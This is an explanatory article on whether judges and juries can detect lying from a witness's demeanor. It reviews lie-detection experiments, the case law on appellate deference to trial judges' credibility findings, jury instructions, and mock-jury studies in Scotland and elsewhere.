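# How well judges, juries and officials can detect lies from demeanor

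## What demeanor is and how lie detection is tested

Demeanor is the way a person looks, sounds and behaves while giving an account, as distinct from what the account says. Courts, juries and asylum officers often rely partly on demeanor when they decide whom to believe, a practice judges have defended for centuries. Since the 1940s, psychologists have tested it by asking people to tell lies from truths. People are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lawyers and researchers disagree about what these results mean for courtrooms.

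Sometimes a court simply has to decide which of two witnesses is wrong. Around noon on April 17, 2010, two cars collided at an intersection in Langley, British Columbia. Su Xiang Hou, a learner driver with her husband beside her, was heading north. Lloyd McMath was heading east on a road he had driven hundreds of times. Both later testified that their light had been green. A municipal engineer knew of no fault in the signals that day, so one of the two had to be wrong. A pedestrian saw the collision but could not say what color either light was.

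In *Hou v. McMath* (2012), Justice Kloegman of the Supreme Court of British Columbia had little evidence beyond the testimony of the two drivers and Hou's husband, who supported her account. McMath's lawyer submitted that Hou and her husband had been argumentative while testifying. Kloegman disagreed, writing that they were testifying through an interpreter, which can be frustrating. She found every witness "credible and forthright", although only one of the drivers could have had the green light.

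Kloegman decided the case by asking which story was more probable. Hou was learning to drive, her husband was coaching her, and they had stopped at a red light in an unfamiliar area, so they had good reason to watch for the light to change. McMath knew that his light stayed green unless a car on the side road triggered it. He had seen no car, and he probably did not notice that the light had changed. A rough calculation of the signal timing also supported Hou's account, and Kloegman held McMath wholly at fault.

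Demeanor did not decide the case. But if the judge had agreed that Hou came across as argumentative, what would that have been evidence of?

### Manner and content

The standard legal definition distinguishes demeanor from the content of testimony. In *SS (Sri Lanka)*, a 2018 immigration case, the English Court of Appeal used "demeanour" for the appearance and behavior of a witness giving oral evidence, "as opposed to the content of the evidence"; the law blog suesspiciousminds reproduces the passage in *Miss Demeanour and her concertina*. *Handle with care*, a study of how jurors deliberate, draws a similar line between the content of an account and its delivery. *Demeanor*, by the law professor Olin Guy Wellborn (1991), divides delivery into face, body and voice. Demeanor therefore includes tone, pace and hesitation, although people tend to picture it as something one sees.

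A transcript offers a rough way to separate content from demeanor. It records content, such as a contradiction, a missing detail or an impossible date, but leaves out demeanor, such as facial expression and tone of voice. Some traits can belong to either category. An answer may be argumentative in its words, which a reader of the transcript can see, or only in its tone. When a witness testifies through an interpreter, the court gets the words from the interpreter and the face and voice from the witness.

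Psychologists use the word "cue" for any feature of behavior or speech that people take as a sign of lying or honesty, whether or not it is reliable. Averted gaze is a familiar example, and hand-wiping is a more unusual one. In *Quercia v. United States* (1933), the defendant had wiped his hands while testifying, and the trial judge told the jury that this was "almost always an indication of lying", though he said he did not know why. The US Supreme Court reversed the defendant's drug conviction.

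### Lying and being wrong

Testimony can be false because the witness is lying or because the witness is mistaken. Wellborn distinguishes a witness's willingness to tell the truth from the capacity to know it, and he observes that courts and lawyers have connected demeanor mostly with willingness.

Canadian courts have a pair of words for this. In a 2009 judgment that the blog Revue de droit criminel quotes in *La différence entre la crédibilité et la fiabilité* (2024), the Ontario Court of Appeal tied credibility to a witness's veracity and reliability to the accuracy of the testimony. Accuracy in turn depends on how well the witness could observe the events, recall them and recount them. A credible witness may still give unreliable evidence. The reverse does not hold, on the Ontario court's account: a witness who is not credible on some point cannot give reliable evidence on it. (A liar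 might hit on the truth by accident, of course, but no court could lean on that.)

Usage of the word "credibility" varies. *Faryna v. Chorny*, a 1951 British Columbia appeal decision, treats powers of observation and memory as part of credibility, in a passage that Alexi's *What is the test for credibility in a criminal case?* quotes. Keith Ashcroft's *Credibility vs Reliability* (2026) reports that the psychologists Brennen, Blandhol and Magnussen found legal definitions of credibility to be "divergent and contradictory" across jurisdictions. In the clearest usage, credibility concerns whether people believe, or ought to believe, a person or an account, while reliability concerns whether the account is accurate.

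Honest error is not rare. Two months after the Langley judgment, another judge of the Supreme Court of British Columbia heard *Shaver v. Lymbery* (2012), about a collision on Vancouver Island in which each side again maintained that its light was green. Justice Power could not say that any witness was deliberately misleading her, and concluded that one party was mistaken. She did not find this surprising, because the crash was traumatic and each side had to reconstruct part of it afterwards to make sense of it. Even a witness whom a court believes will get small things wrong. Hou thought she had waited eight to ten seconds for her green light, but by the engineer's figures the light turns green about 6.4 seconds after a car triggers the sensor.

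Even in principle, therefore, demeanor could help expose lies but not honest mistakes. A liar knows that the story is false, and that knowledge might show in the face or voice, but a sincere witness who is wrong doesn't know it. If Hou had misremembered the light, she would presumably have looked the same as if she had remembered it correctly.

Some judges have claimed that demeanor also shows how accurate a witness is. *Powell v Streatham Manor Nursing Home*, a House of Lords decision of 1935, credits the attentive trial judge with an impression of the accuracy of a witness's "observation and memory" as well as of the witness's trustworthiness. This may be partly right when a witness is visibly unsure, since hesitation can be a sign of a weak memory, but demeanor does not help a judge spot the mistake when a witness is certain and wrong.

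### The standard experiment

Testing how well people detect lies requires statements that are known to be lies. Trials are a poor source of them. Kloegman reached a decision about the traffic light, for example, but nobody later told her whether she was right. Psychologists get around this by producing lies for their studies.

The experimenter has one group of people, the senders, lie on some occasions and tell the truth on others, and keeps a record of which statements are lies. Each statement is usually filmed with sound. A second group, the observers, watch the recordings and say after each one whether it was a lie or the truth. Usually half of the statements are lies, so an observer who guesses at random can expect to be right half the time. The experimenter then compares the observers' answers with the record.

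The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo gathered the experiments of this kind that they could find in English, and their review, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), is still the main reference for the design. It covered 206 reports, with 4,435 senders and 24,483 observers. In a typical study, 41 observers judged 16 statements, each 52 seconds long and from a different sender. Most observers were college students, although about 12% of the groups came from occupations that people associate with skill at catching liars.

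Other features of the design also matter for comparisons with a court. The observers and senders were strangers, and the observers seldom saw how a sender normally behaves. They judged in real time, without training, a polygraph or repeated viewings of the tape. In more than half of the 384 groups, the observers judged senders who were talking with a third person, which is roughly a juror's position when a lawyer questions a witness. The observer talked with the sender in only 33 groups. Over 40% of the groups of senders had a particular motive to lie successfully, and the rest had none.

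In about a quarter of the groups, observers rated honesty on a scale instead of judging each statement to be a truth or a lie, and the researchers compared the average rating of the truths with the average rating of the lies. Even a rating scale is simpler than what a judge may do. As the Canadian lawyers Preshaw and Parlow note, a court can believe all, part or none of what a witness says, and can give different weight to different parts, whereas the usual experiment treats each statement as entirely true or entirely false.

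### Scoring ten statements

Researchers use three terms to report such experiments, and an example with invented numbers illustrates them. An observer watches ten statements, five true and five lies, and answers as follows.

| | Observer says "truth" | Observer says "lie" |
|---|---|---|
| Five true statements | 4 | 1 |
| Five lies | 3 | 2 |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct. The observer judged four truths and two lies correctly, so their accuracy was six out of ten, or 60%.

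Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements true more often than they are. This observer said "truth" seven times, when only five statements were true. The bias raises the observer's score on truths (four out of five) and lowers the score on lies (two out of five), so neither score alone is a fair measure of skill. Someone who believed every statement would get all five truths right and all five lies wrong, for an accuracy of 50%, the same as expected from flipping a coin.

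The base rate is the share of statements in a given setting that are lies. In the example, the experimenter set it at 50%. Suppose the same observer moves to a setting where only 10 of every 100 statements are lies. The observer still believes four out of five true statements, and so judges 72 of the 90 correctly and wrongly calls 18 honest people liars. The observer also still catches two out of five lies, which is four of the ten. Accuracy rises from 60% to 76%, even though the observer is no better at telling lies from truths.

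The observer's "lie" judgments, however, are correct much less often in the new setting, four times out of 22 compared with two out of three in the original ten statements. Someone who wants to know how far to trust a finding that a witness lied needs to know what share of "lie" judgments are correct, and that share depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of statements that are lies.

To address this problem, Bond and DePaulo averaged the percentage correct on truths and the percentage correct on lies for their main measure, which gives 60% in both settings of the invented example. When they calculated how often a verdict of "lie" was right, they used only experiments with equal numbers of lies and truths. Researchers can do this because they know how many lies each experiment contains, but a court does not know what share of its witnesses are lying and has no obvious way to find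 out.

### Three positions

The traditional view is that demeanor is real evidence, which only the people in the room can weigh. An appeal court cannot recover that evidence from a transcript, so on this view it should be slow to overturn the findings of a judge who watched the witnesses.

The opposing view is that demeanor should carry little or no weight. Leggatt (2022), a UK Supreme Court judge, argues in the lecture *Would you believe it?* that the usefulness of demeanor is a factual claim like any other, and that judges should not accept it just because judges always have.

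The middle view gives demeanor a minor role. Under *Faryna v Chorny*, which Kloegman followed in the Langley case, a judge's favorable or unfavorable impression of a witness is one element in testing the evidence, but the evidence must still fit the probabilities of the case as a whole.

Part of the disagreement is about law and procedure, but most of it turns on questions that evidence can help to answer:

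- How accurate are people when they judge honesty by watching and listening? The traditional view needs them to be appreciably better than chance, or at least needs judges and jurors to be better than the students in the experiments.
- Does lying show in behavior at all? If it does, observers may be looking for the wrong things, and training might help. If it does not, there is nothing for training to work on.
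- Do laboratory results hold in court? Wellborn picks out four things that a trial has and the typical experiment lacks: the other evidence in the case, cross-examination, deliberation among jurors, and witnesses who have rehearsed. A defender of demeanor can say that some of these make liars easier to spot, and a critic can say that they make honest people look worse.
- Does judging the words and the evidence work better than judging the manner? Critics of demeanor tell courts to rely on content, and that is good advice only if people are better at it.
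- Must the fact-finder see the witness's face? Courts have had to rule on this for witnesses who wear face veils, and a judge who orders a woman to uncover her face so that others can assess her honesty is assuming an answer to most of the questions above.

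## The case for watching the witness, and why appeal courts defer

The traditional view of demeanor starts from the fact that a transcript leaves things out. Its best-known statement comes from Lord Shaw in *Clarke v Edinburgh and District Tramways Co*, a 1919 House of Lords decision about a tram accident. In the passage Leggatt quotes, Shaw said that witnesses may, by their manner, their hesitation or even "the turns of an eyelid", leave an impression on the trial judge "which can never be repeated in the printed page". Leggatt, who rejects the traditional view, calls this undeniably true but objects to the further assumption that the impression is a good guide to honesty.

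Justice Isaacs had made the argument more fully in the High Court of Australia's *Dearman v Dearman* (1908), which Justice McHugh quoted at length in the same court's *Fox v Percy* (2003). Isaacs said that words in "cold type" may have a very different meaning from the one they had in the witness box, where a look, a stress on one word, a hesitation or an answer that comes too quickly can show the judge how to take them. He accepted that this "unrecorded material" hardly matters in some cases. In others it may properly decide the case, and an appeal court that overrules the judge is then disregarding evidence that it knows existed and cannot examine. Part of this argument is about understanding what a witness meant, which experiments on lie detection do not test. A listener can tell from tone, for example, whether a remark was a joke.

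Lord Sumner put it more bluntly in *SS Hontestroom v SS Sagaporack*, a 1926 House of Lords appeal about a double collision in the Thames, reported in 1927. He described a trial judge who watches the case build up witness by witness and "reads their faces, not a shorthand note". He said appeal judges, who see none of this, are in "a permanent position of disadvantage".

American courts made the same idea part of constitutional law. The confrontation clause of the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to face the prosecution's witnesses. In *Mattox v. United States* (1895), which Wellborn quotes, the Supreme Court said the clause was meant mainly to stop prosecutors from using written statements in place of witnesses. When a witness appears in person, the accused can cross-examine the witness and make them stand "face to face with the jury", so that jurors can judge from demeanor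 whether to believe the testimony.

Many lawyers still see value in watching the witness. Leggatt polled about 200 people at a family law conference in October 2022, just before explaining why he thought demeanor was nearly useless. Of those who responded, 85% said it may offer important information about a witness's honesty.

### What an appeal court may review

Appellate deference is the reluctance of appeal courts to overturn findings of fact by the court that heard the witnesses. Appeal judges normally don't hear witnesses. They read the transcript, or the parts the lawyers point them to, along with the exhibits and the trial judge's reasons. They correct the trial judge's errors of law but have much less freedom to change findings of fact. How much less depends on the country and the kind of finding.

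The usual British test is whether the trial judge was "plainly wrong". In *Clarke v Edinburgh and District Tramways Co*, Shaw told each appeal judge to ask whether they could clearly conclude this without the trial judge's advantages, "sometimes broad and sometimes subtle". The UK Supreme Court explained in *Henderson v Foxworth* (2014), which the Law Society summarizes, that a decision is plainly wrong if no reasonable judge could have made it. Appeal judges who would confidently have decided the other way must therefore leave a finding alone if a reasonable judge could have made it. The exception is when they can identify an error, such as a mistake of law, a critical finding with no basis in the evidence, or a demonstrable failure to consider something relevant.

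US federal appeals courts can overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only if it is "clearly erroneous". The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985). In 1975 a city in North Carolina was hiring a recreation director. The four men on the selection committee chose a 24-year-old man who had just graduated in physical education over Anderson, a 39-year-old schoolteacher and the only woman among eight applicants. She sued for sex discrimination and won. An appeals court read the same record, decided that the job was mainly about athletics and that the man was better qualified, and reversed the decision.

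The Supreme Court reinstated the trial judge's finding because both views of the job were plausible. The Court said that a finding is clearly erroneous when the evidence as a whole leaves the reviewing court with a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". This test applies to findings based on documents as well as testimony, but the Court required "even greater deference" to findings about credibility, because only the trial judge can be aware of variations in demeanor and tone of voice.

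One of the disputed findings did depend on tone. The committee had asked Anderson how her husband felt about her applying, and the trial judge had to decide whether it had asked the men similar questions. Mrs. Boone, the only woman on the committee, testified that it had not, but said she had made a "comment" to the successful candidate about his new bride. The trial judge took the comment as facetious. The appeals court took it as proof that the men had been asked too. The Supreme Court could not tell from the written record which court was right, but found it easy to imagine that Boone's tone as she testified had settled the matter. The dispute was about what Boone meant, which is the use of demeanor that Isaacs had in mind, so the 54% figure for detecting lies does not apply to it.

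Some American appeals require judges to review the facts afresh, but even then they may defer to the trial judge or jury on demeanor. In the libel case *Bose v. Consumers Union*, the appeals court independently reviewed the record to decide whether the publisher had acted with "actual malice", but said that it must leave "questions of demeanor to the trier of fact".

### A father, a son and £285,000

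The UK Supreme Court's *McGraddie v McGraddie and another* (2013) shows how deference can affect the side that loses at trial. In 2005 a Scottish couple living in the United States decided to come home because the wife was terminally ill. They asked their son Rodger, a property developer, to find them a flat in Glasgow, and the father sent the money for it. Rodger bought the flat in his own name without telling his father, and his mother died six days after the couple moved in.

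In February 2007 the father gave Rodger a check for £285,000. Rodger and his partner used about £200,000 of it and a £90,000 mortgage to buy a new house in their own names, and spent the rest on cars, debts and decorating. The father sued, saying the money was for a house for himself. Rodger and his partner said it was a gift.

The trial judge, Lord Brodie, found none of the main witnesses entirely satisfactory. The father was short on detail and gave two explanations of why the sum was £285,000, but he answered with an energy that carried "an air of conviction". Rodger was "casual, even when talking about his mother's terminal illness", and did not always seem to understand his own lawyer's questions. He came across so oddly that, after he testified, his lawyer sought to amend the written case to say that he had an autistic spectrum disorder. Brodie believed the father and decided that he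 could not rely on Rodger's evidence, or on Rodger's ability to interpret what other people had said to him.

The Scottish appeal judges read the record and disagreed. They held that the check was a gift. The father had never been inside the house, his £285,000 did not match its price, and the couple had spent the money openly, which seemed unlikely if they had obtained it by fraud.

The UK Supreme Court restored Brodie's decision. It found little merit in most of the appeal judges' points. It noted, for example, that people buy new houses every day after seeing only the show house, and that the father had simply paid the sum his son asked for. Four points had some substance, including why the father needed his son's help to buy a second home after a year back in Scotland, but Brodie had considered all four. The Supreme Court also criticized the appeal judges for giving no sign that they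 had taken into account how the witnesses gave evidence, which they could not assess from the printed record.

So Rodger had to show that no reasonable judge could have reached Brodie's decision, even though a panel of appeal judges had read the evidence his way. Brodie had relied partly on Rodger's manner, which no later court could check. If Rodger came across badly because he was autistic and not because he was lying, the transcript would not have shown it. Brodie may well still have been right. He had found that Rodger took the title to the first flat without authority, which Rodger no longer contested on appeal, and a man who has done that once is easier to suspect of doing it again.

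### Reasons that do not need demeanor

Appeal courts also defer for reasons that don't depend on seeing the witness. The opinion in *Anderson* lists several. Trial judges gain expertise in finding facts by doing it. Having three more judges repeat the work would take up a lot of court resources and probably add very little accuracy. And the parties have already concentrated their efforts on persuading the trial judge, so the trial should be the "main event".

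The Canadian Supreme Court, in a passage that the UK Supreme Court adopted in *McGraddie v McGraddie*, stressed that a trial judge may spend weeks or months on a case, while an appeal concentrates on the few points that the lawyers choose to attack. The High Court of Australia observed that appeal judges often do not read all the evidence. In *Re B (A Child) (Care Proceedings)*, a 2013 case, the UK Supreme Court added that reconsidering the facts causes delay, and that where facts are hard to establish, a second opinion is no more likely to be right than the first.

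Expertise is the weakest of these reasons for deferring on credibility, because trial judges seldom learn afterwards who was lying, and it is hard to see how anyone improves at a task without finding out about their mistakes. The trial judge's knowledge of the whole case is a much better reason. In the McGraddie appeal, for example, the Scottish appeal judges checked the father's story against the other evidence but never did the same for the son's. The arguments from cost and finality would support keeping any competent tribunal's first decision, whether or not it was especially likely to be right.

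### How much deference would be left

Wellborn thinks demeanor gives a judge almost no information about honesty, but he would still keep the "clearly erroneous" test, since dropping it would multiply appeals and weaken confidence in trial courts. He would remove only the extra protection for credibility findings. He argues that an appeal court should not uphold a finding that looks clearly wrong on the record just because the judge might have seen something in the witness's face.

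In a close case this would change very little. *When Scots Appellate Court may set decision aside* quotes Lord Macmillan's view in *Thomas v Thomas* (1947) that the trial judge's decision should stand if the printed evidence "leaves the facts in balance". If the judge broke the tie by watching the witnesses, and watching is worthless, then the decision was in effect random, but the appeal court's decision would be just as random.

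Deference becomes a problem when the record points one way and the witness's manner points the other. In *Devries* (1993), three Australian judges said that an appeal court must not overturn a finding based on credibility just because it thinks the probabilities are "strongly against" it. The court may step in if the finding is glaringly improbable or contradicted by incontrovertible facts, or if the trial judge misused the advantage of seeing the witnesses. The rule therefore protects some findings that the appeal court believes are probably wrong. Leaving them alone helps to find the truth only if the trial judge learned something from the witnesses that outweighs the record. If demeanor is worthless as evidence, the rule preserves mistakes.

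The effect would also differ from country to country. The American test protects findings of every kind, so it would remain largely intact. Australian appeal courts have been free since *Warren v Coombes* (1979) to draw their own inferences from facts that are undisputed or that the trial judge has found. They defer most to findings that depend on believing a witness. Australian deference therefore depends much more on the value of seeing witnesses, and would weaken more if that value turned out to be small.

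### *Fox v Percy* and after

In April 1992 Barbara Fox was riding a horse up a road in New South Wales when it collided, roughly head-on, with Megan Percy's van at an almost blind bend. Each woman said she was on her correct side of the road. A police constable sketched ten meters of skid marks running straight back from the van, all on Percy's correct side. The trial judge, hearing the case seven years later, accepted the skid marks but believed Fox and the friend who had been riding behind her. He also accepted a traffic engineer's report that tried to reconcile their story with the marks. The state's Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and the High Court of Australia upheld the reversal.

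Three of the judges, Gleeson, Gummow and Kirby, wrote jointly that an appeal court must carry out a "real review" of the trial, and that no "ritual incantation about witness credibility" excuses it. They quoted an English judge, Lord Justice Atkin, who said in 1924 that an ounce of merit in the evidence itself was worth "pounds of demeanour". They said judges had become more aware of studies casting doubt on the ability of judges "(or anyone else)" to tell truth from falsehood by appearances, and that this had encouraged judges to reason as far as possible from documents made at the time, established facts and the apparent logic of events. They kept the older principles about credibility but expected them to matter less often.

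McHugh agreed that Fox should lose, but saw no need to reconsider the existing rules. In his view, an appeal court could already overturn a finding based on demeanor if something pointed "decisively and not merely persuasively" to error, and the skid marks did. The remarks about research were therefore not needed to decide the case. McHugh also said that no persuasive research showed that justice would be better served if appeal courts ignored the trial judge's advantage. He conceded that if appeal courts routinely had video of trials, they would probably have to abandon the present rules on demeanor. Video would let appeal judges see what the trial judge saw, but it would not make demeanor easier to interpret.

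Later Australian decisions have differed on how widely this restraint applies. Bar News' *The problem with fact finding* reports that five High Court judges stated it broadly in *Robinson Helicopter* (2016), saying that an appeal court should leave a judge's findings alone unless incontrovertible facts or uncontested testimony show them to be wrong, or they are "glaringly improbable" or "contrary to compelling inferences". In *Lee v Lee* (2019), a dispute about who had been driving a car, the High Court confined the restraint to findings likely to have been affected by impressions of the witnesses, according to McCabe Curwood's *Who was the driver?* Appeal courts therefore still defer on the findings that depend most on demeanor.

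The research has also reached trial judges. Hearsay, an Australian legal journal, excerpts a judgment from 2024 or later that cites *Fox v Percy* as authority that courts have taken judicial notice of the research, meaning they accept it without formal proof. The judgment calls for particular care with witnesses whose cultural background is unfamiliar to the judge, but it also repeats an earlier ruling that "demeanour may trump the probabilities", as long as the judge's reasons show that the judge properly considered them.

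Other countries show less sign of change. In the United States, courts still routinely cite *Anderson*, and the legal database Syfert lists a Delaware court doing so in February 2026. State courts use similar reasoning. The UNC School of Government gives a 2009 North Carolina appeal, *Yurek v. Shaffer*, as an example of deference to a judge who could assess the witnesses' demeanor. South African judges have been both skeptical and deferential. *Spotting the liar in the witness box* (Gravett, 2018) recounts that their highest appeal court called demeanor "a tricky horse to ride" in 1980, but that a court in 2017 still described the trial court's chance to observe it as an "undisputed advantage".

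### Why have witnesses come to court at all?

If demeanor is such a poor guide, courts could decide cases from transcripts of sworn interviews. Lawyers can cross-examine at those interviews too, so cross-examination alone does not require a live witness at trial. Wellborn thinks transcripts would probably improve judgments of credibility, because they remove misleading signals and leave the words, but he would still keep live testimony.

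One of Wellborn's reasons is deterrence. Someone willing to lie in a lawyer's office may hesitate to do it in a public courtroom, in front of the judge, the jury and the person the lie will hurt. The committee that drafted notes to the US Federal Rules of Evidence likewise thought the solemnity of the occasion and the risk of public disgrace would probably impress a witness. If so, live testimony makes the evidence more truthful before anyone has to judge it. Wellborn offers this as a possibility and cites no experiment that measured it. Deterrence may also depend partly on witnesses believing that their lies will show, so publicizing the research on lie detection could weaken it.

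The US Supreme Court relied on a related idea in *Coy v. Iowa* (1988). Two 13-year-old girls had testified in a sexual assault case from behind a screen that kept them from seeing the defendant. Although the jury could fully observe the girls' demeanor, the Court reversed the convictions, reasoning that it is harder to lie about someone "to his face" than behind his back. Two years later, it held that the right to face-to-face confrontation can give way when a child would be too distressed to communicate.

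Wellborn finds the same concern in Sir Walter Raleigh's 1603 treason trial. Raleigh demanded that the court produce his accuser, Lord Cobham, whose statement the prosecution was using against him. He believed that Cobham had taken back the accusation and would not repeat it in person. He did not plan to cross-examine Cobham or to have the jury study Cobham's face.

Wellborn's other main reason is that live testimony may be essential if a trial is to seem fair. He argues that it is probably more important for the people who have to live with the outcome to accept it than for it to be accurate. A losing party who has told the story directly to the person deciding the case has at least been heard, which may matter a good deal to them even if the judge would have done just as well with a transcript.

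## What juries are told about demeanor and what they do with it

American judges commonly tell jurors to consider how a witness looked and behaved on the stand. They do this in jury instructions, which explain the law and the jury's task. Judges usually adapt these from standard texts called pattern instructions, so the same phrases appear in many trials.

### What judges tell jurors

*Judging Demeanor* (Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr, 2025) quotes several of these pattern jury instructions. One for Virginia and West Virginia refers to a witness's "manner of testifying and demeanor upon the witness stand". Federal instructions frequently mention the "manner of the witness while testifying". In a 2009 Massachusetts model instruction, the judge lists demeanor along with frankness, intelligence, apparent memory and whether the testimony is reasonable, and asks jurors to draw on their common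 sense and experience of life. North Carolina's phrase is "manner and appearance", according to the UNC School of Government.

None of these phrases describes what an honest manner looks like, so jurors can follow the instruction whether they think liars look away or stare.

English judges put the point less directly. *The Crown Court Compendium Part I* (Maddison, Ormerod and colleagues, 2024), the guide that judges in England and Wales use when directing juries, suggests telling jurors not to take so many notes that they miss the witnesses' "manner/demeanour". Its example direction on identification warns that some witnesses "appear to be reliable, even when they are not". That warning is about honest mistakes, however, and a juror could accept it and still expect to spot a liar. These quotations come from the July 2024 text. The current version is the Judicial College's *Crown Court Compendium*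 (2026), an October 2025 edition with a March 2026 update.

Scottish judges have been more explicit. Under the 2021 edition of the Judicial Institute's *Jury Manual*, they told jurors to "look at the content of witnesses' evidence, their body language in giving it", to compare the testimony with the other evidence, and to make allowances for witnesses who felt nervous or overawed in court. The manual, updated in October 2026, has a chapter on false assumptions about rape, other sexual offenses and domestic abuse.

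Canada's 2018 model instructions and a 2021 guide for judges in the Australian state of Victoria, both quoted in *Handle with care*, give a more general warning that testifying is stressful and that "looks can be deceiving". In New Zealand, Lyonel Taniwha appealed his conviction because the trial judge had not given the jury a demeanor warning tailored to the case. The Supreme Court considered whether and when judges should give such a warning, and dismissed his appeal (Courts of New Zealand, *Lyonel Manurewa Te Pou Taniwha v The Queen*, 2016).

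The wording of jury instructions can be slow to change. The English advice about note-taking was the same in 2024 as in 2020, although *Handle with care* had argued in 2022 that judges should stop presenting demeanor as a reliable guide.

### Sixty-four juries watch two trials

Researchers in Scotland may not ask real jurors what they said in the jury room. So for *Handle with care*, the law professors James Chalmers, Fiona Leverick and Vanessa Munro worked with the polling company Ipsos MORI and filmed actors performing two mock trials in the High Court in Edinburgh. In one, a man accused of a stabbing outside a bar said he had acted in self-defense. In the other, a man accused of raping a former partner said she had consented.

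Each film lasted about an hour and included legal directions from a real judge, who gave the standard Scottish advice about body language and nerves. The researchers showed the films to 863 members of the public eligible for jury service, who formed 64 juries, 32 for each trial. They recorded each jury deliberating for up to 90 minutes. The main purpose was to study features peculiar to Scottish juries, such as the "not proven" verdict, but the recordings also showed how jurors decided whom to believe.

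All 64 juries discussed the content of the testimony. Fifty-six considered whether someone had a motive to lie, and 50 compared testimony with other evidence. Fifty-four juries also discussed how witnesses delivered their testimony. The table shows how many juries mentioned each feature at least once.

| Feature of delivery | Assault juries (of 32) | Rape juries (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Body language | 23 | 25 |
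| Nervousness | 15 | 12 |
| Level of emotion | 3 | 24 |
| Calmness | 7 | 5 |
| Confidence | 4 | 7 |
| Hesitation | 6 | 5 |

Averted gaze was one of the signs of lying that jurors mentioned most often, and many mentioned hand movements, though neither is a good sign of lying. One juror said that when a witness began moving his hands, "that's when he started to lie". Another voted guilty because the accused had fidgeted, pulled at his fingers and kept looking to the right, which stuck out to the juror "like a sore thumb".

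Everyone judging a trial had seen the same film, but some jurors disagreed about a witness's manner, and sometimes even about what the witness had done. On one jury in a rape trial, a juror who claimed to be familiar with body language distrusted the accused because he had "looked to the left quite a bit". Another juror said that the accused had maintained eye contact, but thought he had become more and more nervous and wrung his hands.

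The jurors disagreed even more about the woman in the rape trial. The actor playing her became upset several times, and once someone had to ask whether she could continue. Some jurors thought nobody could fake such distress. Others thought she was not distressed enough or was putting on an act. One juror complained that she had shown too little emotion. When another pointed out that she had been shaking, the first replied that she should have shown more panic. Almost nobody commented on how emotional the man in the assault trial was, although he too was describing an attack.

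Some jurors also held the content of her testimony against her. Her account was detailed and matched her injuries, which would normally make a witness more believable, but some jurors thought it sounded rehearsed, or that she had made up a story to fit the bruises. Telling jurors to concentrate on content might therefore not have helped her much.

### What the mock trials can show

The witnesses were scripted actors, so there was no true answer about who was lying, and the study could not measure jurors' accuracy. The researchers counted a feature if a jury mentioned it even once, so the table does not show how much any feature affected the verdict. The judge had also invited jurors to consider body language, which may have made them discuss it more.

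Some Scottish lawyers doubt that mock trials are a good enough basis for changing what judges tell juries. Cusine, in *Mock trials no substitute for the real thing*, argues that people read body language all the time. Cusine's examples are a pub customer who leaves after an angry look and a judge who explains a point again after seeing puzzled faces in the jury box. These are good examples of reading mood or understanding, but neither involves deciding whether someone is lying.

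Another critic, Ross, suggested that mock jurors would be more likely to attribute fidgeting to lying than to nerves, because an actor has nothing to be nervous about. In Scottish Legal News' *The truth about jurors and body language*, the researchers replied that jurors in 27 of the 64 juries had cited the witnesses' nervousness. They saw no reason why people's beliefs about body language would change in a real jury room.

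Research on real jurors is somewhat more reassuring. *Handle with care* describes a 1999 New Zealand study in which researchers interviewed 575 jurors from 48 criminal trials. Most seemed to have judged credibility carefully and mainly by the content of the testimony. But jurors describing their reasoning afterwards may forget parts of it or leave out embarrassing parts, which is one reason to record mock juries instead.

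Other experiments have changed a witness's manner while keeping the words the same. Ellison and Munro had members of the public watch a live mock rape trial in which the complainant gave the same account either calmly or with visible distress. Jurors called her "cold" or "calculating" when she was calm, and most found her more credible when she was distressed. In 2014 McKimmie and colleagues found that mock jurors were less likely to convict when an eyewitness looked away while testifying. Their participants saw or heard only three minutes of testimony, without cross-examination, so the effect in a full trial might be smaller.

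### Watching a defendant who does not testify

A defendant who doesn't testify still sits in front of the jury throughout the trial. Jurors who study the defendant can only be looking for signs of guilt or character, not lies, because the defendant has given no testimony.

In *Commonwealth v. Ruiz*, a Massachusetts case that Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr describe, Carlos Ruiz and Yaritza Delacruz stood trial together for heroin trafficking. The evidence came from an apartment they had shared as a couple, and neither testified. During deliberations, the jury asked the judge whether it could consider the defendants' body language as evidence. The judge answered that body language was not evidence, but that jurors could consider what they had observed of the defendants' demeanor during the trial. It is hard to see how a juror could apply that distinction. An hour later the jury convicted Ruiz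 and acquitted Delacruz.

A Massachusetts appeals court upheld the conviction in 2021. The body language may have made no difference, since the jury could have had other reasons to treat the two defendants differently. In a similar case, *State v. Barry*, the trial judge told jurors that "evidence includes what you witness in the courtroom", and in 2015 the Washington Supreme Court found no constitutional error.

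Prosecutors also draw attention to the defendant's manner, and they have treated very different kinds of behavior as incriminating. In *United States v. Mendoza*, the prosecutor asked jurors whether, in the defendant's seat, they would be "as calm as he has been for the last two days". Other prosecutors have pointed to a defendant's nervousness, laughter or tears. Federal appeals courts disapproved of the remarks in all four cases. The *Mendoza* court called them an error but upheld the conviction, partly because jurors will inevitably look at a defendant. Some state courts are more permissive. Georgia's highest court held in 2008 that prosecutors may comment on the facial expressions of a defendant who has not testified.

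Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr argue that the main problem with judging defendants by their demeanor is propensity reasoning, which means inferring that people committed a crime because they are the type to do it. American courts generally don't let prosecutors use a defendant's bad character in this way, because jurors may give it too much weight. The two law professors think demeanor leads jurors to reason this way anyway. A juror notices how the defendant looks, infers what kind of person that is, and convicts partly because such a person seems likely to break the law. Jurors infer character from looks using generalizations from their own culture, so a defendant from a different background may find it harder to look innocent.

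They think the courts' usual objections don't address this problem. Some judges object that the defendant's appearance is outside the formal record, but this is too broad, because the life experiences that jurors are supposed to use are outside the record too. Others object that commenting on it punishes the defendant for staying silent, but this is too narrow, because it doesn't protect defendants who testify from being judged by their appearance.

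The propensity argument fits some cases better than others. In *Armstrong v. State*, an Arkansas prosecutor asked jurors to recall how the defendant had reacted to photographs of his dead wife, and said the defendant had shown them that he was "a cold dispassionate killer". The prosecutor was plainly inferring character from demeanor. The prosecutor in *Mendoza* seems to have meant that an innocent man would have been more nervous, which is a claim about how people react to being on trial. That claim may be just as unreliable, but the rule against character evidence does not so obviously forbid it.

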